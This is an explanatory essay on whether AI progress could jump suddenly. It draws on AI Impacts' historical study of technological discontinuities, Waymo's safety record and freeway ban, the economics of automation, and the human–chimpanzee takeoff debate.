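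A rough calculation shows how the delay made the jump bigger. If ships' speed rose in a straight line, a jump of 351 years implies that they were gaining about 0.222 knots a year. The size of the jump is then:

jump in years = (speed of the first plane to cross − speed expected of ships that year) ÷ 0.222

Suppose planes also gained speed steadily, from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919, or 5 knots a year. The jump would have depended on when they gained the range:

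| Year planes gain the range | Plane speed (knots) | Expected ship speed (knots) | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 | 24.7 | 6 years |
| 1909 | 56 | 26.0 | 135 years |
| 1914 | 81 | 27.1 | 243 years |
| 1919 | 106 | 28.2 | 351 years |

Each year of waiting added more than 21 years to the jump, although planes improved at the same pace throughout. The early rows overstate planes' speed relative to ships, because they compare a plane's top speed over a short distance, 30 miles an hour, with ships' average speeds over a whole crossing. Grace thinks that on a fair comparison the Wright brothers' plane was probably not ahead of the ships.

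Another flight in 1919 shows that a fast plane without enough range could still take longer than a liner to cross the Atlantic. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, a plane made the crossing in several stages. Its longest stage covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days.

The record also jumped long before most travellers noticed any difference. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, companies did not start to give up their transatlantic liner services until the 1950s. One flight can change the record in a day because the record depends only on the best crossing, while the average speed of all passengers can change only as fast as people switch from ships to planes.

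### The first intercontinental missile

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. By Grace's estimate, the shortest time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts estimates that the missile traveled at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

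Range was again the entry threshold, but here it also determined the speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so, like a thrown ball, it has to go fast to go far. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels horizontally at:

horizontal speed = √(g × range ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A range of 1,600 miles requires about 6,900 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic in the 1950s was therefore bound to beat the record by a huge margin.

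The same formula shows that rockets were already much faster than airliners before they could cross the Atlantic. A missile with a range of only 300 kilometres travels at about 2,400 knots, eight times the speed of the Lockheed Constellation, the airliner that set an Atlantic record in 1945. AI Impacts is unsure exactly how fast the R-7 flew. But for the jump to equal less than a century of progress at the earlier rate, the missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

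A jump was not inevitable in the long run. If rockets had improved no faster than planes, planes might have reached similar speeds by the time a rocket could cross the ocean. But rockets were improving faster, so the record for delivering a weapon was going to jump once they were fast enough for intercontinental range. Grace argues that someone who followed both trends could plausibly have predicted this.

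A large jump on one graph therefore need not surprise someone who looks at several. Its timing depends on the lagging axis, and its size depends on the axes that are ahead. A forecaster who looked only at record crossing times would not have predicted the jumps that came with the plane and the missile.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

Two cases do not show how often this happens. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the group last made major updates to in April 2020.

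Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the researchers offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples of jumps. They also asked on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this produced around ninety suggestions, but they had not started or had not finished investigating about fifty of them. They chose which suggestions to pursue based partly on whether they could find data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

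For each new point in a trend, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous point. Suppose a measure was at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention raises it to 800, the gain of 200 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the method counts no jump.

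The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which were at least a century. Many were in trends so irregular or short of data that a large departure was not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend, which AI Impacts calls "robust". Only 20 of the 88 passed, and 14 of those were at least a century. Ten events caused these 14 large, clear jumps:

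| Event | What jumped | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | First working cable across the ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Replaced a very poor first cable |
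| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Gave up accuracy and payload for distance |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons | Planes gained the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | A busy crossing and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | A new source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons | Rockets gained the range |
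| A new superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | A new class of materials |

On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 1 per cent in any decade. This average gives each trend equal weight, however many years it covers. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all the trends, the rate was only about 0.02 per cent a year, largely because some trends include thousands of years with poor data.

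Such jumps are rare, but they accounted for 14 per cent of the total improvement in the average trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it wrote its 2018 review of the arguments about AI. The finished study traced its 88 jumps to 63 separate events.

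### How far to trust the rate

AI Impacts chose trends that its researchers thought might jump, so it regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The researchers may still have missed some jumps, because they studied several trends over only part of their history.

Nuño Sempere tried to get around the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 12 (24 per cent) had made a big jump at some point. He assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, leaving four, which he rounded to about 10 per cent of technologies. If each technology in that 10 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of jumping in a given year, the rate across all technologies is about 0.1 per cent a year.

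This matches AI Impacts' 0.001, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The one-third was a guess, and Sempere counted whole technologies while AI Impacts counted measures. His 1 per cent also depends on the starting date, which was 1750 or a technology's beginnings if they were later. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, the rate was only a tenth as high, because people had worked on some of them for thousands of years.

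AI Impacts also found that most of the jumps it identified happened after 1800, although this may be because more data survives from recent times. A rate of jumps based on all of history could therefore be too low for a modern technology such as AI.

The size of a jump depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, was about 400 years ahead of a trend in which ships grow by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. But the growth of naval ships fits a curve that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

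The 1919 flight has a similar problem. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, points out that people at the time could not have known whether liners were getting faster by a constant amount or by a constant percentage. The record rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to 26 knots in 1909, or about 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate, liners would have reached the flight's 106 knots about 105 years after 1909. The flight would then have been about 95 years ahead rather than 351, just short of the study's cut-off for a large jump.

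Later crossing times fit the straight line better. *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833–1952* reports that the *Mauretania* crossed in four and a half days in 1907 and that no liner beat this until the *Queen Mary* took half a day off it 30 years later. The larger figure therefore better describes how far ahead of ships planes were, while the smaller one better indicates how wrong a forecaster would have been.

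Korzekwa gives the second transatlantic telegraph cable as a case where the method misleads. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. The second performed about as well as other good cables of its time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts it as a jump of 1,335 years, but anyone forecasting in the 1860s would have asked how soon someone would lay a cable that worked.

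Grace expected more careful work to correct many details of the study, but she would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three. The broad finding that large jumps happen, but are uncommon in any one trend, seems reliable. The figure of 1 per cent per decade could easily be several times too high or too low.

A commenter on Sempere's post argued that with enough hindsight and digging in archives, almost anything will look continuous on some graph, even if only a few specialists were following it at the time. The commenter asked whether large ships were a case of gradual progress from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere replied that he had not dug for continuity, and had classed several technologies as jumps even though they went through many versions. But the commenter was right that gradual progress can still surprise people who aren't following it. People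 could have predicted the missile only if they knew how fast rockets were improving, and much of that work was secret.

### Which measures jump

AI Impacts found far more jumps in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the product's whole purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. For jumps of a century or more, the averages were 2 and 0.3.

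Sudden jumps probably happen partly because designers can improve one feature by giving up others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. But the shells were small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

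People may also leave more room for a jump in features that they care less about. Liner companies wanted the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and liner speeds improved in small steps. AI Impacts found that after planes took over, competition for the Atlantic record seems to have declined, and the record moved in larger steps. AI Impacts considers this only weak evidence.

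The 2018 review gives a theoretical reason why value for money should jump less than technical performance. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second, and the best existing guns reach 100 metres a second. Gun makers will be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. If they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but buyers get little more value for their money because the new gun costs so much more. In the later study, none of the three measures that accounted for both cost and performance jumped, though three is too few to prove much.

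AI sometimes follows this pattern. For example, o3's improvement on visual puzzles would have looked much bigger to someone who saw only its scores than to someone paying about 600 times the price of a human's answers.

Noticing bicycles is a single feature of driving, just as speed is a single feature of a crossing. The uneven-skills argument therefore predicts jumps in measures of a single feature, which is where AI Impacts found most of them. It gives less reason to expect a jump in the overall value of AI, which also depends on cost and on the skills that have only just become good enough. A jump in a single feature can still matter a great deal. The first intercontinental missile was a jump only in speed, but it cut the warning time for an attack from hours to minutes.

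### If replacement is common, why are jumps rare?

AI Impacts' first reply to the uneven-skills argument is that it has little to do with AI in particular. Whenever one kind of process replaces another, the new one is likely to be uneven compared with the old. Such replacements do not seem very rare, but large jumps do. So, according to the AI Impacts review, unevenness cannot produce large jumps very often. (It also replies that people can often use part of a new technology alongside the old one.)

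AI Impacts said it would reconsider this view if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. It thought the jumps might occur in measures that are hard to track, or might look like the uninteresting case in which the first example of something takes a count from zero to one.

At least two of the ten events in AI Impacts' study, the flight of 1919 and the missile of 1957, arose this way. The first transatlantic telegraph is arguably a third. The telegraph was already in use on land and was much faster than any ship, but it could not carry messages across the ocean until someone laid a cable. When Grace described the results in 2020, she noted the pattern in planes and missiles and asked whether it was common, but did not answer the question.

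Even if entry thresholds explain three of the ten events, they would rarely cause a jump in an average trend. If such a trend has a 1 per cent chance per decade of a large, clear jump, entry thresholds would account for about 0.3 percentage points of that. AI Impacts' reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who expects a jump merely because one technology is replacing another.

The argument from the base rate is much weaker against somebody who already knows that a technology is far ahead on one measure and held back by another. In early 1919, a forecaster who knew how fast planes were, and how close they were to the necessary range, would have been foolish to give the Atlantic record a 1 per cent chance of jumping in the next ten years. The relevant rate is how often a jump follows when those conditions hold. That rate can't be calculated from the study, because AI Impacts sampled trends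 that might have jumped and did not count the replacements that failed to produce a jump.

A few cases from the same research suggest that the conditions matter:

- Cars had no entry threshold to pass before they could use jet engines in attempts on the land speed record. When jet cars arrived, progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year, but there was no jump of more than ten years compared with the trend across all the records. The graph bent sharply upwards instead.
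- Radio was another new way to send a message across the Atlantic, but AI Impacts doubts that it caused a jump in message speed. Telegraph cables were already fast, so radio had no great lead to bring.
- In 1931 a plane took the record for travelling around the world from an airship. In Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, this was a jump of 11 years or about 40, depending on whether one measures travel time or its logarithm. A plane circling the Earth can land to refuel, which probably explains why range held planes back less than it did over the Atlantic.

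These examples fit the entry-threshold explanation, but there are only a few, and it is easy to explain each one after the fact. Four of the ten events, including the clearest jumps, were in speeds across the Atlantic, where a plane or cable that gets only most of the way is useless. Few purposes have such a sharp minimum. How far the cases apply to AI depends on whether the work people want from it has a similar minimum or whether AI that can do only part of the work is still useful.

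AI's history so far shows little evidence of jumps. The study covered two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in labelling photographs up to 2012, and neither jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. But even a weak chess program can be rated and a poor photo labeller still gets a score, so neither measure required a minimum level of ability.

A "jump" can mean a leap in one AI's intelligence during training, or a new system doing much better than the one before it. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, says that people often misread him as predicting the first kind. He expects different developers to build AI in different ways, and some new systems to improve much more steeply than the old ones. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means the second kind.

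The 1919 flight fits both descriptions. Planes were a new kind of machine that was improving faster than ships, and the record jumped when they took it from ships, though their own speed had risen gradually. The record then rose by about 7 knots a year from 1919 to 1945, compared with less than a quarter of a knot a year when ships held it. Grace noticed something similar across the study. Progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it, but it is what we would expect if jumps often happen when a faster-improving technology takes over.

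### Starting high

Another argument in the 2018 review, "starting high", is that a new technology can begin far above zero on a measure where there was no earlier progress. The first roller coaster added only one to the number of roller coasters, but the most joy anyone had got from riding one went from zero to quite a lot. The first plane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of tiny planes first. AGI might likewise start at a high level on some measure that matters.

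The review lists three reasons to expect a sudden jump from AGI in particular. AGI would be unusually novel, so it might introduce new measures of performance. Fully developed AGI would be extremely powerful, so even the simplest working version might be too. And there might be no useful low-quality versions, just as half a word processor is no use to a writer.

AI Impacts answers that a new measure is important only if it affects something people already care about. If AGI had some new trait that could transform the economy, it would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have long been improving. Jumps in broad measures like that are rare, so important technologies that start at a high level of performance should be rare too. AI Impacts also points out that people are an example of general intelligence that works while far from perfect. Early language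 models have since become another example.

In the 1919 flight, the speed of planes flying non-stop across the Atlantic went from nothing to 106 knots in a day. As AI Impacts would predict, a broader measure, the speed of anything crossing the Atlantic, jumped at the same time. But AI Impacts also thinks it unlikely that any technology starts high on an interesting measure, and the plane and the missile both did. They could start high because they had improved for years at shorter distances, where their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record.

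## Whether AI replaces people all at once or task by task

Steady progress ends in a jump only if AI's strengths go unused until its weakest skill is good enough. AI Impacts argues that this usually doesn't happen, because people can use a new technology for what it does well and do the rest themselves. For example, it says driverless cars won't cause a jump in how well cars navigate, because human drivers already follow directions from a computer.

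AI Impacts concedes that a person and a machine working together are less efficient than a single system that does everything, and that people cannot use all of a machine's strengths. For example, if a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed.

Whether people can make use of a machine's strength seems to depend on how often the work has to pass between them. A driver needs a direction every few minutes and can easily read it from a screen. Steering needs constant small decisions, and a person who had to approve each one would slow the computer down to human speed. Automatic emergency braking falls in between. The car takes over for a second or two, does one simple thing and gives control back, so the driver benefits from the computer's reactions only in that situation.

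Using AI also doesn't make a person cheaper to employ. If someone has to sit in a car for the whole journey in case something goes wrong, the owner still has to pay them, however much of the driving the computer does. So as people use more AI, their work can gradually get better and safer, while speed and cost may change more abruptly once nobody needs to be there.

### Driverless cars and bicycles

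In 2018, AI Impacts used driverless cars noticing bicycles as a hypothetical example. There is now real data from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that these cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, than it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

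| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The cars injure cyclists about a seventh as often as human drivers would. This estimate rests on only nine crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 94 per cent. Their advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, probably because a car can do little to stop another driver from running into it.

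Crash figures don't directly measure how well a car notices bicycles. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a badly injured cyclist in San Francisco sued Waymo, claiming that its car had stopped beside a bike lane and a passenger had opened a door into her path. To prevent such a crash, the car would have to notice the bicycle and also either choose a better place to stop or warn the passenger in time.

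The figures are also Waymo's own, though an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found much the same. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Critics mentioned in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that such studies compare new cars full of expensive sensors with ordinary traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. If they are right, human drivers could get much of Waymo's advantage by buying a newer car, which would support AI Impacts' reply.

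Despite this record, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar mistakes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars had also had trouble with flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut.

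Waymo's safety record doesn't conflict with the freeway ban, though the headline of Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts the two. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether the cars are safe there.

Waymo's cars have the kind of uneven abilities that Grace described. They are far better than people at avoiding collisions with cyclists and apparently worse at recognising that a road is closed.

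### Opening one road at a time

Authorities let driverless cars onto some roads before others, whereas AI Impacts' example assumed they would keep the cars off the road until they were safe in all circumstances. Google began its driverless car project, now Waymo, in 2009 with freeways already in mind, but the public service started in Phoenix in 2020 and spread to other cities later. Freeway rides began only in November 2025, in three areas and at first for only some riders, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. A year later, Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas but offered freeway rides in only five, according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. After being banned from California freeways, Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere but continued its other rides.

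Other companies are introducing driverless vehicles on different types of road in a different order. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the truck developer Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

Each opening can still cause a small jump. When the service starts in a new city, the city suddenly has a driver much better at avoiding cyclists than any it had before. But the average driver hardly changes, because people still drive most of the cars. People in the United States drive about three trillion miles a year, so they cover the distance of all Waymo's driverless miles in under an hour. If driverless cars with Waymo's record took over another tenth of all driving each year for ten years, the number of cyclists injured in crashes with cars would fall quickly but without a discontinuity, by 8.6 per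 cent of its present level each year.

Opening roads to self-driving cars one at a time also makes each jump in performance smaller. When the cars began protecting cyclists in Phoenix in 2020 by avoiding them better than human drivers do, their advantage was probably smaller than it is now. If every city had waited until the cars could handle floods, school buses and construction zones, that advantage would still be growing, but no one would be benefiting from it yet.

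This approach works only if people can tell which situations a machine can handle. An insurer could give AI the routine claims and keep the difficult ones for its staff. Waymo can decline trips that need a freeway because every freeway is on the map, but a new construction zone might not be. Prunty and colleagues argue that predictability therefore matters more than the number of failures. A weaker system that fails only at known kinds of task may be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people would have to check all of the stronger one's work.

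### Waiting for a complete replacement

To use AI for part of a job, a company has to choose the tasks, connect the AI to company records, check the AI's work and train staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that this work might take longer than building a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company much as a new remote employee does. Companies would then get little value from the systems that came before the remote worker, and AI's economic value might jump when it arrived, even if AI's abilities had improved steadily.

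The evidence so far supports about half of this argument. Prunty and colleagues write that the promised productivity gains have largely failed to appear, partly because organisations can't tell which tasks they can safely give to AI. Business leaders often rank unreliability above cost or limited ability as an obstacle to using AI. But people have not waited until AI can fully replace a worker before using it. Many mathematicians, for example, acknowledge its help in papers they still write themselves.

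In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a job people give to AI. They combined records of how people use Anthropic's models with lists of the tasks in each occupation and the order in which workers do them. The tasks that AI does come one after another more often than they would by chance. When similar tasks appear in different jobs, AI is more likely to do the ones that come just before or after other tasks it does. Where the tasks that suit AI are scattered through a job, it does a smaller share of them. A language model worked out the order of tasks for most occupations, which could have introduced errors, but the same patterns appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

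Demirer and colleagues explain this by the time it takes to check AI's work. A data scientist might define a question, fetch the data, analyse it, write a report and present the results. If AI does the middle three steps separately, the data scientist has to check its work three times. If it does them in one go, the data scientist checks only the report. That saves time only if AI is likely to get all three steps right. If it gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it will get all three right 22 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, that rises to 86 per cent. Somewhere between those two levels of reliability, handing over all three steps together becomes worthwhile.

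*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. Companies may have to automate a group of tasks together even if the machines have improved smoothly. So Aschenbrenner is right that handing work back and forth is costly, but companies can reduce that cost by giving AI several consecutive tasks, which can be much less than a whole job.

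Machines can suddenly take over work from people without suddenly changing how much gets done. A company trying to minimize costs will switch to a machine as soon as it is slightly cheaper than a person, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that when automation is continuous, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. The paper estimates that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers.

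Output will jump only if something stops companies from switching until long after the machine has become the better choice. A legal ban could do that, and so could a large one-off cost of reorganising, though recovering that cost would use up part of the company's gain. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the drop-in worker arriving fairly abruptly. If each new system needs a little less help than the last to fit into a company, more companies will find it worth using each year, and the value will arrive in stages.

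### When the worst-performed task limits output

In some jobs, doing most of the tasks well is not much use. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe. Economists call the tasks in such jobs "weak links", or speak of "O-ring" production, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for a bad seal.

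A simple example shows how weak links affect the gains from AI. Suppose a worker needs ten hours to produce a report, one hour for each of ten tasks. AI takes over the tasks one by one and does each instantly and at no cost.

| Tasks AI does | Worker's time per report | Reports in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 1 | 9 hours | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 hours | 2 |
| 8 | 2 hours | 5 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 10 |
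| 10 | none | no limit from the worker's time |

Automating the first five tasks adds one report in total. Automating the ninth adds five, and automating the tenth removes the limit on output. AI does each task instantly from the day it takes it over, but for a long time the tasks left to the worker keep most of that speed from increasing output.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy. If AI does some tasks with unlimited productivity and nothing else changes, output rises to the following multiple of its old level:

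(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that went on those tasks before automation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is one half, the formula gives the same results as the table. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, perfectly automating a third of the economy, roughly all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, would raise output by just under a fifth.

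These results depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, automating the same third would more than triple output. Jones and Tonetti take most of their evidence from past automation, but a general AI that could rearrange the work around its weaknesses might make tasks easier to substitute for one another than they have been so far.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one ability can have a modest effect on output. It is less reassuring about what happens when AI can also make the decisions, because the tasks AI can't do limit output, and much of the gain comes only when the last few are automated.

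Even once AI can do all the work that people do, output will not become infinite. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's work, notes that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may change slowly. Some of these will then limit output.

Workers may benefit from automation as long as a few tasks are left to them. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a person whose other tasks are automated can spend more time on the remaining ones and do them better. Their work becomes more valuable because everything the machine does depends on it, so their wages can rise.

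An uneven AI could be very dangerous well before it was very productive, because producing something useful may require every link to hold, while an attacker needs to break only one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to break into the financial system.

### Running many copies

A person takes decades to raise and train, but anyone with enough computers can copy an AI. If one human-level system appeared, its developer might soon run a huge number of copies. The abstract of Aschenbrenner's talk *Situational Awareness* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024) describes a scenario with hundreds of millions.

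AI Impacts describes why developers might already have enough hardware to run many copies of a human-level system when they finish training it. Training a system takes much more computing power than running it, and searching for a good design takes more still. Suppose training uses as much computing as running one copy for a million years. A developer who completed the training in 100 days could then use the same machines to run about 3.65 million copies at once.

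AI Impacts replies that almost all software can be copied onto many computers, and that this rarely causes a jump in progress. Someone who writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers, but those computers already have audio players that are only slightly worse. Similarly, the first human-level AI would replace huge numbers of slightly weaker AI systems. AI Impacts thinks copying can make an existing jump larger but can't create one. Human-level AI built in 2018 would have spread quickly and changed a great deal, but only because it would already have been so far ahead of everything else. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may have missed a stronger form of the argument.

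AI's recent history fits this reply fairly well. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did so before any AI was human-level at everything, and developers were already running earlier models in large numbers. The world would have millions of copies of a slightly worse AI before it had millions of copies of a human-level one.

However, a slightly worse system may be much less useful if it needs human supervision, because the number of people available then limits the number of useful copies. If each copy needs an hour of supervision for every ten hours of work, one person can supervise ten copies. If it needs an hour in a hundred, one person can supervise a hundred, and if it needs none, only hardware limits the number. The useful workforce would grow in steps if the need for supervision fell gradually. It would jump if a new system needed almost no supervision and its predecessor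 had needed a lot, even if the new system were only slightly better at the work itself.

Waymo's fleet shows that copying software can suddenly change what existing machines do, even when adding machines takes time. The company has about 4,000 cars and has to obtain each new one, so the fleet can't grow suddenly. But the cars run the same software and so share its faults. After three of them drove into the same closed stretch of road, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides within a week in all five areas where it offered them. An update that fixed the fault could put thousands of cars back on the freeways almost as quickly, if regulators allowed it.

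## Whether a missing insight would make ability jump

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic broke the speed record for the crossing by a huge margin, although planes had become faster gradually. Some people who work on AI risk expect AI's ability itself to jump. They think AI may lack a single insight or be just below some threshold, so that one small step could make a limited system far more capable than people.

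If they are right, AI could overtake people suddenly even if its skills were fairly even. Uneven skills could make the jump larger. If the missing insight supplies the only skill that AI still lacks, its leads in all the others become useful at the same moment.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky often cites human evolution to argue that AI ability could jump. Scott Alexander describes the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an account of Yudkowsky's debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects mostly gradual progress. The number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to what the animals could do, but the second was followed by language, mathematics, guns and spaceships.

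The argument has three premises:

- People achieve vastly more than chimpanzees.
- Human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly in size and design.
- AI developers may at some point make a similarly small change with a similarly large effect.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the change was less sudden than it sounds, since it took about seven million years and passed through intermediate species. *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and it spread across much of the Old World without dominating it as modern people do.

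Seven million years is still only 1.4 per cent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when Alexander starts his count of evolutionary history. AI research began in the mid-1950s, and 1.4 per cent of its history is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, since there is no reason to expect AI research to keep pace with evolution, but it does show that intermediate stages could pass too quickly to give much warning.

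Christiano objects to the third premise. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and a chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science or technology, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unmade for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they are unlikely to pass up a trivial change that would make a product ten times better.

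AI Impacts makes the same objection and also concludes that if selection had favored human-like success all along, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains could probably have become humanlike but somewhat less capable.

This objection assumes that evolution missed some easy improvements. Perhaps it didn't, and culture is simply of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the first mistake ends the chain. Counting the inventor, the average number of individuals who ever have the skill is:

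1 ÷ (1 − p)

That is 10 individuals when p is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. Steady improvement in copying therefore makes knowledge last much longer. If this is why culture took off so late, the cause lies in how culture works, and AI developers could see the same steep rise however hard they tried to make useful systems. But catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills would start to last at different times, and culture as a whole would grow more smoothly than the formula suggests.

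Christiano also assumes that developers won't have blind spots of their own. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Training also rewards what developers can measure, which may not be what they want. A skill that training doesn't reward could lag for a long time, much as skill with technology did among apes. Still, Christiano could be right even if developers don't foresee every important skill, as long as they notice when a partial version of one makes a system more useful.

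Yudkowsky conceded that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it, since our ancestors became general by accident, through selection for things like making handaxes and outwitting one another. He described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as having a shallow kind of generality, with less depth than a chimpanzee but a very wide range. But he did not accept that a system with nearly human depth and a tenth of the practical impact would have to come before a fully general one.

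Events since then fit Christiano's view better. Language models have become deeper with each generation, and people were using them for serious work long before any could match people at everything.

Another objection is that individual people may not be so much cleverer than chimpanzees. Many psychologists think that people do better mainly because they learn from one another and build on what earlier generations knew. Chimpanzees are close to small children in working memory and in their grasp of physical objects, but far behind them in learning by imitation. Children who grow up without human contact do not become impressive thinkers. People also had modern brains long before they took up farming about 10,000 years ago.

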